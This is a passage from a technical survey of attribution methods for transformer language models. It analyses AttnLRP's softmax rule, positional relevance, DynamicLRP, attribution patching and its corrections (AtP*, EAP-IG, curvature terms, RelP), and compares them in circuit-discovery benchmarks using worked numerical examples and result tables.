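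$$R(a_i) = \sum_p \frac{a_i v_{ip}}{2\,y_p}\,R(y_p), \qquad R(v_{ip}) = \frac{a_i v_{ip}}{2\,y_p}\,R(y_p)$$

The second step passes the weights' relevance through the softmax to the scores:

$$R(s_i) = s_i\Big(R(a_i) - a_i \sum_k R(a_k)\Big)$$

The third step treats each score as a sum of products $q_r k_{ir}$ and again gives half of each product's relevance to the query and half to the key. The epsilon rule then carries relevance from the queries, keys and values back to the tokens. In normalization layers, AttnLRP uses the same fix as Ali and colleagues.

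The softmax rule comes from a linear approximation around the actual scores. The derivative of weight $a_j$ with respect to score $s_i$ is $a_j(1-a_j)$ if $i = j$ and $-a_j a_i$ otherwise. Multiplying each derivative by $s_i$, dividing by $a_j$ and summing the relevance from all weights gives the formula above. Arras and colleagues prove that this rule is the same as applying Gradient×Input to the softmax.

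AttnLRP therefore needs no special backward pass either. The softmax keeps its ordinary gradient, and each product gets half of its gradient, as in MambaLRP:

```python
def half(y):
    return 0.5 * y + 0.5 * y.detach()

s = half(q @ k.transpose(-2, -1)) / d_k**0.5
a = torch.softmax(s, dim=-1)       # ordinary gradient
y = half(a @ v)
```

This approach was 1.8 to 2 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software on the base-size BERT model and about 1.6 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B. The original software computes relevance explicitly in every layer.

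The head with two one-dimensional tokens from the previous section shows how the methods differ. Its tokens are 1 and −1, its attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and its output is 0.5.

| | Value-only | AttnLRP | Gradient×Input | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.750 | 0.426 | 0.956 | 1.5 |
| Token 2 | −0.250 | −0.074 | −0.044 | −0.5 |
| Query | 0 | 0.103 | 0.412 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 0.500 | 0.456 | 1.324 | |

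AttnLRP gives the query some credit, though less than Gradient×Input does. The sum is close to the output here, but only by chance. In general, if $g$ is the gradient with respect to the head's output, AttnLRP's scores for one head sum to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}R(y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Cov}(s, v)^\top g$$

The second term contains the same covariance between attention scores and content that inflates Gradient×Input. With tokens of 3 and 1 and a query of −0.549, the covariance is negative, and the attributions sum to 0.54 while the output is 1.5.

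### Where the missing relevance goes

The loss occurs in the softmax. Take two scores, 2 and 0, which give weights of 0.881 and 0.119. Suppose the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none. The softmax rule gives

$$R(s_1) = 2\,(1 - 0.881) = 0.24, \qquad R(s_2) = 0\,(0 - 0.119) = 0$$

Only 24% of the relevance reaches the scores. If the second weight has the relevance of 1 instead, the first score gets −1.76 and the second gets 0, so the total has the wrong sign and is larger in magnitude than the original 1.

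Adding up the rule over all scores shows why. With $\bar s = \sum_i a_i s_i$ for the average score, weighted by attention,

$$\sum_i R(s_i) = \sum_i (s_i - \bar s)\,R(a_i)$$

Conservation would require this to equal $\sum_i R(a_i)$, which is true only by coincidence. If all scores are equal, nothing gets through.

You and colleagues nevertheless write that AttnLRP's rules conserve relevance locally, while Arras and colleagues write that the softmax rule does not. Achtibat and colleagues take a position in between. They concede that the rule "technically violates" conservation, but regard the missing relevance as preserved because a bias absorbs it, as in a linear layer. In their linear approximation, each weight is a sum of terms for the scores plus a constant:

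$$a_j = \sum_i \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial s_i}\,s_i + b_j, \qquad b_j = a_j\,(1 - s_j + \bar s)$$

The constant $b_j$ receives a share of $1 - s_j + \bar s$ of the weight's relevance. This share is 0.76 in the first example and 2.76 in the second, which brings both totals to 1. The disagreement is therefore about whether the bias counts as a recipient. If it does, the rule conserves relevance, but the bias belongs to no token, so the scores in each layer do not sum to the output.

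The loss can be large in practice, as the HiLRP tests on image transformers showed.

Achtibat and colleagues defend the bias by pointing out that a softmax over $N$ scores outputs $1/N$ even when every score is zero. A linear layer with a nonzero output for a zero input has a bias, and they argue that the softmax effectively has one too. This is a good reason not to give the scores all the credit, but it does not justify how much credit the bias absorbs. In the example, two zero scores would give weights of 0.5 each, but the constants in the approximation are 0.67 and 0.33 because they also include the error of the linear approximation.

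The defense also conflicts with the equal-split rule in the first step. Achtibat and colleagues derive that rule from a Shapley value in which both factors have a baseline of zero. But attention weights sum to 1, so they cannot all be zero, and the argument about the bias implies a baseline of $1/N$ for each weight. Suppose there are two tokens, and a weight of 0.95 multiplies a value of 10. With a baseline of 0.5 for the weight and 0 for the value, the Shapley value assigns 2.25 to the weight and 7.25 to the value, whereas equal split assigns 4.75 to each.

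### Adding a constant to every score

A softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If we add 1 to both scores in the example, they become 3 and 1 and the weights stay the same. Yet with a relevance of 1 on the first weight, the rule now gives

$$R(s_1) = 3\,(1 - 0.881) = 0.36, \qquad R(s_2) = 1\,(0 - 0.119) = -0.12$$

The total is still 0.24, but the second score now appears to lower the output. The relevance of a single attention score therefore means little.

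The effect on tokens can be much smaller. If such a constant comes from a bias in the key projection, which adds the same number to every attention score for a given query, the tokens' relevance scores do not change. The constant's contributions to the query's relevance cancel because the derivatives with respect to the attention scores sum to zero, and the constant's contributions to the keys' relevance go to the key bias.

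### Why AttnLRP does not enforce conservation

The totals would match if one distributed the bias's relevance equally among the scores, as Voita, Sennrich and Titov did, or passed each weight's relevance unchanged to its own score, as Chefer and colleagues did. Both methods can assign relevance to a score of zero. If the second weight in the example has a relevance of 1, Chefer and colleagues' method gives all of it to that weight's score, which is 0. The next step divides by that score to distribute the relevance between query and key, so the result becomes enormous.

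Achtibat and colleagues saw this happen when they asked LLaMA 2 7B how high a 1922 expedition climbed on Mount Everest. With either method, relevance values reached about $10^{15}$, and the heatmaps looked like random noise. AttnLRP and the value-only rule produced values between −4 and 4. AttnLRP's highest score was on the correct number in the text, while the value-only rule put much of its relevance on the token that marks the start of the sequence.

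A third option is to leave out the bias and divide by the linear terms alone. This can reverse the signs of the scores, because the linear terms can add up to a negative number while a softmax weight is always positive. Every rule that Achtibat and colleagues considered therefore either loses some relevance or gives unstable scores.

### Too little credit for a clear match

AttnLRP's main advantage should be in cases such as "Aunt Sally", where the second "Aunt" makes an induction head attend to "Sally". In the idealized version, the value-only rule gave the second "Aunt" no credit, even though replacing it removed 9 of the 9.5 points that the head added to the score for "Sally".

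Suppose that only one other token competes for attention and that its score is 0. A weight of 0.95 on "Sally" then requires a score of 2.94. AttnLRP gives half of the 9.5 points to the value at "Sally" and half to its weight. The softmax rule passes on

$$2.94 \times 4.75 \times (1 - 0.95) = 0.70$$

The query at the second "Aunt" and the key at "Sally" each get 0.35, and the bias gets the remaining 4.05. AttnLRP therefore gives the match some credit, but the query's share is small for an effect of 9. The softmax is nearly flat when one weight is close to 1, so a method based on its local derivative assigns little credit when the match is clearest.

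Achtibat and colleagues discuss this flatness mainly for a softmax at the end of a network, where it can stop relevance altogether. They suggest raising the temperature there, that is, dividing the scores by a larger number before the softmax. They note that inside attention, half of the relevance always continues through the values.

AttnLRP sends only half of a head's relevance to the values, so content that passes through the values of several heads in a row loses half of its relevance at each one. After three heads, it has an eighth of what the value-only rule would give it. Residual connections carry relevance past the heads without this loss. Compared with the value-only rule, AttnLRP therefore shifts relevance from information that heads moved between tokens to information that stayed in place, unless enough relevance returns through the queries and keys.

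### Tests against the value-only rule

Three groups have compared AttnLRP directly with the value-only rule. In the table, "deletion" is the area between two curves, one for removing the least relevant inputs first and one for removing the most relevant first. Higher is better in every row, but deletion scores from different experiments are on different scales.

| Test | Model | Value-only | AttnLRP | Source |
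|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, movie reviews | LLaMA 2 7B | 1.72 | 2.50 | Achtibat and colleagues |
| Deletion, next word | LLaMA 2 7B | 7.85 | 10.93 | same |
| Deletion, images | ViT-B-16 | 6.06 | 6.19 | same |
| Top token is in the answer | Mixtral 8x7B | 0.50 | 0.96 | same |
| Top token is in the answer | Flan-T5-XL | 0.91 | 0.94 | same |
| Rank of the verb's subject | BERT base, large | 0.637, 0.521 | 0.705, 0.580 | Arras and colleagues |
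| Rank of the verb's subject | GPT-2 small, XL | 0.706, 0.754 | 0.634, 0.658 | same |
| Rank of the verb's subject | Llama 3.2 1B, 3B | 0.533, 0.622 | 0.814, 0.764 | same |
| Match with leave-one-out, review sentences | BERT base | 0.52 | 0.22 | You and colleagues |
| Match with leave-one-out, full reviews | BERT base | 0.26 | 0.25 | same |
| Deletion, review sentences | BERT base | 0.79 | 0.83 | same |
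| Deletion, full reviews | BERT base | 6.75 | 6.36 | same |

AttnLRP scored highest in every comparison in its developers' own deletion and question-answering experiments, but its lead varied widely. On images, the choice of rule for linear layers mattered far more than the treatment of attention. Giving extra weight to contributions with the same sign as a layer's output raised the value-only rule's score from 2.53 to 6.06, and also sending relevance through the softmax added only 0.13. For image models, Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax if speed is important.

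The largest gap was on Mixtral, a language model that routes each token to some of its feed-forward "experts". Achtibat and colleagues attribute this gap to the model's additional nonlinear parts, namely the softmax that chooses the experts and the gated feed-forward layers. If they are right, the result supports AttnLRP's rules as a set but provides little evidence about sending credit to queries and keys.

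They also used AttnLRP to find influential neurons in Phi-1.5, a small language model that completes "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". They switched off a neuron that responds to text about cold places and strongly amplified one that responds to text about sweets. The model then continued a similar prompt with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". This confirms that the neurons affect the output, but both are in feed-forward layers, where the value-only rule can also score neurons, so the experiment does not test the relevance assigned to queries and keys.

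**Subject–verb agreement.** Arras and colleagues built their benchmark from misleading Wikipedia sentences, in which at least one noun between the subject and the verb differs from the subject in number, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". An automatic parser identified the subject, and the experiment used only sentences in which the model preferred the right verb form. The measure in the table is the average of 1 divided by the subject's rank, so it is 1 if the subject always has the highest score. An earlier benchmark used the first subject in the sentence even if it belonged to another verb, which lowered one method's score on GPT-2 from 0.81 to about 0.60.

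AttnLRP did better than the value-only rule on both BERT models and both Llama models, but worse on both GPT-2 models. ALTI-Logit, which holds the attention weights constant as the value-only rule does, beat both methods on the GPT-2 models, with 0.808 and 0.852. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking differs between model families.

Llama's gated MLPs could explain part of its large gap. Arras and colleagues define the value-only method's signal-take-all rule for products in general, though their only example is attention. They state that AttnLRP splits credit for products equally, and they do not specify a rule for the MLP gates. If they applied the general rules there too, the two methods also differed in every feed-forward layer of Llama, and the gap reflects more than the attention rules. But gated MLPs cannot be the whole explanation, because neither BERT nor GPT-2 has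 them, and AttnLRP still did better than the value-only method on one and worse on the other.

Llama's start token may be another cause. On the 1B model, the value-only rule ranked the subject first or second in 69% of sentences. Combined with the rule's average of 0.533, this means the subject came first in at most 38% of sentences, so another token often ranked above it. The same calculation for AttnLRP puts the subject first in 67% to 74% of sentences. A start token that attracts relevance, as in the Mount Everest example, would produce this pattern.

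**Agreement with leave-one-out.** You et al. tested BERT classifiers on single sentences from movie reviews (the SST dataset) and on full reviews (IMDB). In a leave-one-out test, they hid one token at a time from the attention layers, measured the change in the output, and correlated these changes with each method's scores. The value-only rule matched leave-one-out much better on sentences, with a correlation of 0.52 compared with 0.22, but the methods barely differed on full reviews. They suggest this is because tokens in long texts are more strongly related to one another.

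The deletion scores suggest the opposite. AttnLRP was slightly better on sentences and slightly worse on full reviews. Leave-one-out itself scored only 3.14 in the deletion test on full reviews, less than half the score of either LRP method. This may be partly because the test removed blocks of 16 tokens, while leave-one-out removed one at a time. A close match with leave-one-out is therefore not evidence that a method will do well when many tokens are removed together.

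You et al. conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error, but their comparison doesn't isolate that rule, because the value-only rule also replaces the equal split. As in their digit experiment, they also rescaled each text's scores to sum to 1. The sum of AttnLRP's scores can differ in sign from the output, so rescaling may have reversed the signs of some of its scores and lowered its correlation.

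They then switched to the value-only rule in only some of BERT's 12 layers. On sentences, switching the last six layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, while switching the first six raised it only to 0.29. This supports their claim that most of the error comes from the middle and later layers. On full reviews, however, switching the first seven layers raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.30, and switching the last two lowered it to 0.20.

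### Relevance for token positions

Once relevance reaches the queries and keys, a method can also estimate how much of it belongs to a token's position. A transformer needs to encode position to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Older models add a position vector to each token's vector at the input. Many newer ones, including Llama, use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position.

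Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that earlier LRP methods ignore positional information. For models that add a position vector to each token vector, they use the epsilon rule to divide relevance between the two. In image transformers of three sizes, the position vectors accounted for 9% to 22% of the relevance. Token scores that leave out this share cannot sum to the output.

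For rotary encoding, they treat the rotation as another factor in a product and give it half of the relevance of each rotated query and key. They collect this positional relevance separately in every layer, keep only the positive parts, and add the total to the token's ordinary AttnLRP score. This cannot work with the value-only rule, which assigns no relevance to queries or keys.

The combined scores usually did better than AttnLRP, often by a small margin. In an insertion test on movie reviews with LLaMA 2 7B, the area under the curve rose from 0.779 to 0.796. With Llama 3 8B, it rose from 0.365 to 0.377 on multiple-choice questions and from 0.559 to 0.562 on predicting the next word. On images, the combined scores were better at identifying the parts the model didn't need, but in half of the comparisons they were worse at identifying the parts it needed most.

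The positional scores alone reached 0.771 on LLaMA 2 7B, close to AttnLRP's 0.779. On a smaller Llama model, they reduced the output error in the insertion test from 8.07 to 3.92, while the combined scores reduced it to 4.92.

Bakish and colleagues take this as evidence that position carries information that other methods miss. Their rule for rotary encoding makes this hard to establish, because it gives the rotation half of the relevance whatever the rotation does. The rotation gets half even at position zero, where all the angles are zero and it changes nothing. The relevance they call positional is therefore closely tied to the total relevance of a token's queries and keys. The gain may come from how the method adds up this relevance across layers. When they did not collect it separately in each layer, the area on LLaMA 2 7B fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's.

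They also offer a proof that the rules for rotary encoding conserve relevance. The proof assumes that AttnLRP already does so, but its softmax rule does not, and the final scores leave out all negative contributions. A further example is meant to show that existing rules can miss the effect of position entirely. Every token in the example has the same value vector, and existing rules give every token a score of zero. But the example also omits the softmax. With a softmax, the weights sum to 1, so averaging identical values always gives the same output. Neither the tokens nor their positions would then have any effect, and scores of zero would be correct.

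### One rule for each operation

Applying LRP to a new architecture usually takes manual work. For example, the original AttnLRP software needs a modified copy of each model it supports. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, introduced DynamicLRP to avoid this. It has a rule for each basic operation, such as addition or matrix multiplication, rather than for each type of layer, and it follows the graph of operations that PyTorch records to compute gradients. It leaves the choice of rules open.

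This graph does not store everything LRP needs. The derivative of $a + b$ is 1 for both terms, so PyTorch does not keep $a$ and $b$, but LRP needs their values to divide relevance between them. DynamicLRP leaves a placeholder, which Lee and Millan Arias call a promise, and continues backward until it finds a stored activation. It then recomputes the missing values from that activation and passes on the deferred relevance. The running time is proportional to the size of the graph, as in an ordinary backward pass.

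DynamicLRP has rules for 47 kinds of operation, which covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including Llama 3.2, the speech recognition model Whisper and Mamba. Lee and Millan Arias tested the quality of the scores on only four models. In question answering, the highest-scoring token was in the model's own answer in 97.5% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 98.6% for Flan-T5-large. Only the Flan-T5 test used AttnLRP's rules for attention. On an image transformer, DynamicLRP skipped the softmax and matched the AttnLRP software in a deletion test, where both scored 1.46. DynamicLRP processed 9.7 images per second, compared with 6.0 for the AttnLRP software, but used 1.6 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1.0.

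Having a rule for an operation doesn't guarantee a good explanation of it, especially when the operation is a multiplication. In a graph of basic operations, an LSTM gate, the final gate of a Mamba block and the gate of a SwiGLU layer are all multiplications, and the graph doesn't mark which factor is the gate and which is the signal. MambaLRP got its best results by using different rules for different products in the same block. To reproduce those results with DynamicLRP, a person would have to specify what each multiplication does in the model.

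## Gradient estimates of interventions on products

Researchers who study a model's internal parts often want a score that predicts how much the output would change if one part had a different activation. They could measure the change by intervening on that part, but a large model has too many parts to test one by one, so they estimate the effects from gradients. These estimates are inaccurate when a change reaches both factors of a product, and when a softmax puts nearly all its weight on one token.

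### Activation patching and attribution patching

Activation patching starts from two prompts that differ in one detail. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". In the second prompt Mary gives the bag, so the right completion is "John". This task is known as indirect object identification, and the output $f$ is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". To test an activation $n$, one runs the model on prompt $x$, replaces $n(x)$ with its value $n(x')$ from the other prompt, and lets the rest of the model continue as usual:

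$$I(n) = f\big(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x')\big) - f(x)$$

Every activation needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching replaces the run with a linear estimate:

$$\hat I(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^\top \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial n}\right|_{n(x)}$$

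Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all activations at once. Nanda calculates a speedup of about 30,000 times when estimating the effect of every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. Nanda recommends the method for finding candidates, which activation patching can then check. For this purpose, missing an important part is worse than flagging an unimportant one.

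Attribution patching is Gradient×Input with the second prompt as the baseline (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026, *Matryoshka Attribution*), so it has the same trouble with products.

Noising patches activations from the altered prompt into the original run and measures the damage, while denoising does the reverse and measures the recovery. The two effects would have the same size in a linear model, but products make them differ.

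### The missing joint effect

Suppose a gate is 0.5 and a signal is 2 on one prompt, and the gate is 1 and the signal is 4 on the other. Their product rises from 1 to 4, a change of 3. The gradient estimate from the starting point is only 2, with $2 \times 0.5 = 1$ from the change in the gate and $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ from the change in the signal. It omits the joint term, which is the product of the two changes, $0.5 \times 2 = 1$.

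| Method | Gate | Signal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching from the low values to the high ones | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Patching from the high values to the low ones | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Integrated Gradients, low to high | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

The first two rows hold for both activation patching and attribution patching. A product is linear in each factor, so the gradient correctly predicts the effect of changing only the gate or only the signal. Adding the two separate effects gives the wrong total in either direction.

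The estimate for a single activation fails when that activation feeds both factors, as the input of a gated MLP does. If the gate is $x/4$ and the signal is $x$, their product is $x^2/4$. Patching $x$ from 2 to 4 raises the product by 3, but attribution patching predicts a rise of 2 because the derivative at $x = 2$ is 1. Patching $x$ from 4 to 2 lowers the product by 3, but attribution patching predicts a fall of 4. Integrated Gradients uses the average derivative between the two points, 1.5, and multiplies it by the change in $x$, which gives the correct change of 3.

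Integrated Gradients is less suitable for predicting the effect of patching the gate alone. It gives the gate a score of 1.5, which is a fair share of the joint change, but patching only the gate has an effect of 1 in one direction and 2 in the other.

### A flat softmax

If two tokens have attention scores of 10 and 0, the first gets a weight of $a = 0.99995$. Setting its score to 0 lowers the weight to 0.5, a fall of about 0.5. The derivative of the weight with respect to that score is $a(1-a)$, or 0.000045, so the gradient estimate for a change of 10 is a fall of only 0.0005. This is too small by a factor of about 1,100.

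Reversing the patch produces the opposite error, an overestimate. When the two scores are equal, the derivative is 0.25, so the gradient estimate for raising one score from 0 to 10 is an increase of 2.5 in its weight. The actual increase is about 0.5, because the weight starts at 0.5 and cannot exceed 1.

Kramár and colleagues found signs of this problem in the language model Pythia-12B. They ranked its activations twice, once by true effect and once by the attribution patching estimate. Many of the activations that attribution patching ranked far too low were queries and keys, and patching them often changed an attention weight substantially.

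### Recomputing the softmax

The repair by Kramár and colleagues, AtP\*, computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after them. If $a$ holds a query's attention weights and $a_{\text{patched}}$ holds the weights after a query or key changes, the estimate is

$$\hat I(n) = \big(a_{\text{patched}} - a\big)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial a}$$

The estimate for a key is the sum of this expression over all the queries that can attend to it. In the example above, the first factor contains the full drop of 0.5. Recomputing the weights separately for every key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length, but Kramár and colleagues found a shortcut that reduces this to the square. Correcting the estimates for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

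The formula applies only to patches made directly at a query or key. If the patched activation lies in an earlier layer, its effect on later attention weights is still estimated from the flat gradient. The formula also uses the original value vectors, so it leaves out the joint effect when a change reaches both the attention weights and the values.

The second part of AtP\* handles effects that nearly cancel. Suppose an activation adds 1 to the output directly and subtracts 0.95 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the effect through later layers by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, and a moderately important activation looks negligible. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time, re-estimate the effect each time, and average the absolute values. This takes one backward pass per layer. On the Pythia-12B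 attention activations, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax.

### Averaging gradients between two prompts

Circuit discovery is the search for the small set of parts and connections in a model that performs a task. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimated the effect of every connection with attribution patching and removed the least important ones. Averaged over their tasks, this method recovered known circuits better than earlier methods, which used activation patching.

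Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, improved on it with EAP-IG, which averages gradients over several inputs between the two prompts. Applied to a single activation instead of a connection, the estimate is

$$\hat I(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^\top \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial n}\right|_{x^{(i)}}, \qquad x^{(i)} = \tfrac{i}{m}\,x + \big(1 - \tfrac{i}{m}\big)\,x'$$

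where the prompts are sequences of token vectors. Hanna and colleagues compared the results with circuits that researchers had found by hand. On indirect objects, EAP-IG and plain attribution patching found the connections about equally well. On a task where the model must name a number greater than one in the prompt, EAP-IG was better for both parts and connections.

Arora and colleagues object that this formula is not quite Integrated Gradients. An internal activation generally doesn't move in a straight line when the input does, so each gradient should be multiplied by the activation's change at that step. They found that the two versions agree closely in practice.

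A more important difference is what else changes along the path. EAP-IG moves the whole input, so all activations change together, and the gate in the earlier example gets a score of 1.5. If we instead move only the gate's activation and leave the rest of the model at the original prompt, the gate gets 1, which is the true effect of patching it alone. Moving activations one at a time requires separate backward passes for every part of the model. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) estimates that, with ten steps per attention head, this takes about 25 GPU-days per task on models with 8 billion parameters or more.

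### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang propose a cheaper correction. Let $\delta$ be the change in the activation and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to it. Their estimate adds one term to attribution patching:

$$\hat I_2(n) = \delta^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial n} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

For $x^2/4$, the second derivative is $1/2$ and $\delta$ is 2, so the added term is 1, which equals the missing joint effect. This term can be computed with one extra backward pass, without constructing $H$.

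The correction helps much less with a flat softmax, because the curvature there is also tiny. In the example with scores of 10 and 0, it raises the predicted fall from 0.0005 to 0.0027. Zhang and Wang therefore also offer a version that splits the change into smaller steps and corrects each one. With five steps, the predicted fall is 0.45.

They tested both versions on the five parts with the largest true effects for each task and measured the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. On indirect objects, the single correction lowered the error from 18.1% to 12.0% for GPT-2 and from 19.8% to 8.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Five steps lowered it to 3.0% and 3.5%. On Pythia-410M, where the patches were unusually large, the single correction overshot and raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, while five steps lowered it to 18.0%. Most of the error remained on a factual recall task, where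 it fell only from 53.2% to 48.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Zhang and Wang also use the added term to identify estimates that may be unreliable. They divide its size by the size of the original estimate and flag ratios above 0.3. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated tokens ranked 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching. Its ratio was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th. On GPT-2's indirect-object task, correcting only the flagged parts achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation.

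Zhang and Wang also argue that repairs at a single nonlinearity, including AtP\*, must be incomplete. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of a neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. This is strong evidence against estimating the error from local curvature, but weaker evidence against AtP\*, which computes the new attention weights exactly and was not included in their comparison.

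### Replacing gradients with LRP coefficients

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula for attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient $\rho$ from LRP:

$$\hat I_{\text{RelP}}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^\top \rho(n)$$

LRP multiplies an activation by the coefficient to get the activation's relevance. Since the rules for transformers do nothing more than treat certain factors as constants, RelP takes as much compute as attribution patching.

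The main test used 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts that swap the two names. For each model, the researchers correlated the estimates with the results of activation patching, separately for the outputs of attention layers, the outputs of MLPs, and the residual stream (the running sum to which all layers add their outputs). Each cell gives the correlation for attribution patching, then for RelP.

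| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195, 0.992 | 0.979, 0.962 | 0.753, 0.968 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.551, 0.993 | 0.961, 0.982 | 0.671, 0.884 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006, 0.956 | 0.461, 0.965 | 0.740, 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507, 0.967 | 0.981, 0.986 | 0.728, 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501, 0.948 | 0.879, 0.903 | 0.695, 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717, 0.981 | 0.933, 0.965 | 0.684, 0.922 |
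| Qwen2-7B | 0.471, 0.622 | 0.395, 0.569 | 0.230, 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910, 0.952 | 0.942, 0.956 | 0.391, 0.769 |

RelP raised the average correlation for MLP outputs from 0.48 to 0.93, with the largest gain on GPT-2 large, from 0.006 to 0.956. For attention outputs, the average rose from 0.82 to 0.91. Most of that gain came from GPT-2 large and Qwen2-7B, while the correlation for GPT-2 small fell slightly. RelP may be less accurate on larger models, since its correlations on Qwen2-7B are between 0.55 and 0.62.

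GPT-2 has no gated MLPs, so the GPT-2 results do not show that splitting credit between a gate and a signal works. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the equal-split rule only for Qwen2 and Gemma2. On GPT-2, RelP differs from attribution patching by treating the divisor in the normalization layers and the multiplier inside GELU as constants. Like SiLU, GELU is an activation function that multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1.

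Treating the divisor as a constant can make the gradient estimate more accurate. For example, suppose a layer divides a vector by its length, and a patch changes the vector from (10, 0) to (0, 10). The first entry of the output falls from 1 to 0. At (10, 0) the gradient of this entry is zero in both directions, so attribution patching predicts no change. With the length held at 10, the predicted fall is 1, which is correct because both vectors have the same length. Nanda had already observed that attribution patching fails for large activations such as the residual stream, and suspected that the normalization layers were the cause.

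### What fixed attention weights hide

The published list of RelP's rules includes the value-only rule, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not apply it in their experiments. They used the ordinary gradient through attention, so RelP's high correlations are not evidence that a method can ignore queries and keys in this task.

Treating attention weights as fixed should make attributions less accurate on indirect-object prompts. In the usual account of how GPT-2 small handles these prompts, earlier heads detect which name occurs twice, and this information changes the queries of later heads so that they attend to the other name. Fixing the attention weights leaves this influence out of the earlier heads' attributions.

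Arora and colleagues tested RelP both with fixed attention weights and with the ordinary gradient through attention. They ranked all attention heads, MLP layers and the input by RelP score, kept the top-ranked parts as the circuit, and gave the others their activations from the altered prompt. They measured how much of the original difference between the two answers' scores remained, and averaged this fraction over circuits of many sizes. A random ranking gives an average of about 0.25.

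With fixed attention weights, RelP scored 0.25 on GPT-2's indirect-object prompts, no better than random. With the ordinary gradient, it scored 1.41. The same change raised the score from 0.64 to 1.57 on Gemma-2-2B, but lowered it from 1.11 to 0.41 on Llama-3.1-8B and left it at 0.25 on Qwen2.5-0.5B. Fixing the weights can therefore make RelP miss most of a circuit, but using the ordinary gradient instead does not reliably help.

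### Single patches and whole circuits

The same experiment covered 12 combinations of models and tasks, including arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. The next table gives averages for the main methods. Compactness measures how often the right answer still ranks above the other one, with more weight on small circuits.

| Method | Score difference kept | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching, denoising | 0.28 | 0.06 |
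| Gradient×Input (attribution patching) | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP, attention weights fixed | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| RelP, ordinary gradient through attention | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| Activation patching, noising | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Node Pruning (learned mask) | 1.35 | 0.36 |
| DBM (learned mask) | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Matryoshka Attribution (learned mask) | 2.06 | 0.48 |

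Gradient methods are used to approximate activation patching, yet Integrated Gradients and AttnLRP found better circuits than either denoising or noising. This is probably because of how patching scores products. If two factors are both zero on the altered prompt, restoring only one leaves their product at zero, so denoising gives both a score of zero. Noising attributes the whole product to each factor. Because a circuit contains many parts, an estimate that includes a share of their joint effects can rank them better than an exact measurement of each part alone.

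Accurately estimating single patches and producing a good ranking for circuits are therefore different goals. GIM, the method from *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, uses a softer softmax in the backward pass and LRP-like rules elsewhere. In Zhang and Wang's tests of single patches, its errors were larger than those of attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, but in the circuit comparison it scored 1.31, almost three times the score of attribution patching.

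As Arora and colleagues define them, AttnLRP and the second version of RelP differ only in attention, where AttnLRP applies the equal-split rule by halving the gradient at each of the two products. The halving raised the average score from 0.85 to 1.32, and the score on Llama's indirect-object prompts from 0.41 to 1.88. Forcing the softmax to conserve relevance as well lowered the average to 0.56, which fits the instability of earlier rules of this kind.

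Integrated Gradients needed more than five steps. It averaged 0.82 with five, 1.30 with ten and 1.29 with thirty. The flat softmax may be the reason. In the example with scores of 10 and 0, as the higher score is lowered to 0, almost all of the change in its softmax weight happens when the score is close to 0. Five evenly spaced gradients, taken as in the formula above, recover 0.25 of the fall of 0.5, and ten recover 0.37.

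Matryoshka Attribution learns its masks by gradient descent instead of using a fixed rule for dividing credit. It gives every part a score, draws a random number of parts to keep, and partly replaces the rest with their activations from the altered prompt. It then adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer, and repeats the procedure with other prompts and circuit sizes. Arora and colleagues prove that the first step of plain gradient descent yields, on average, a weighted form of Integrated Gradients minus its mean over all parts. Later steps can also depend on which other parts are missing.

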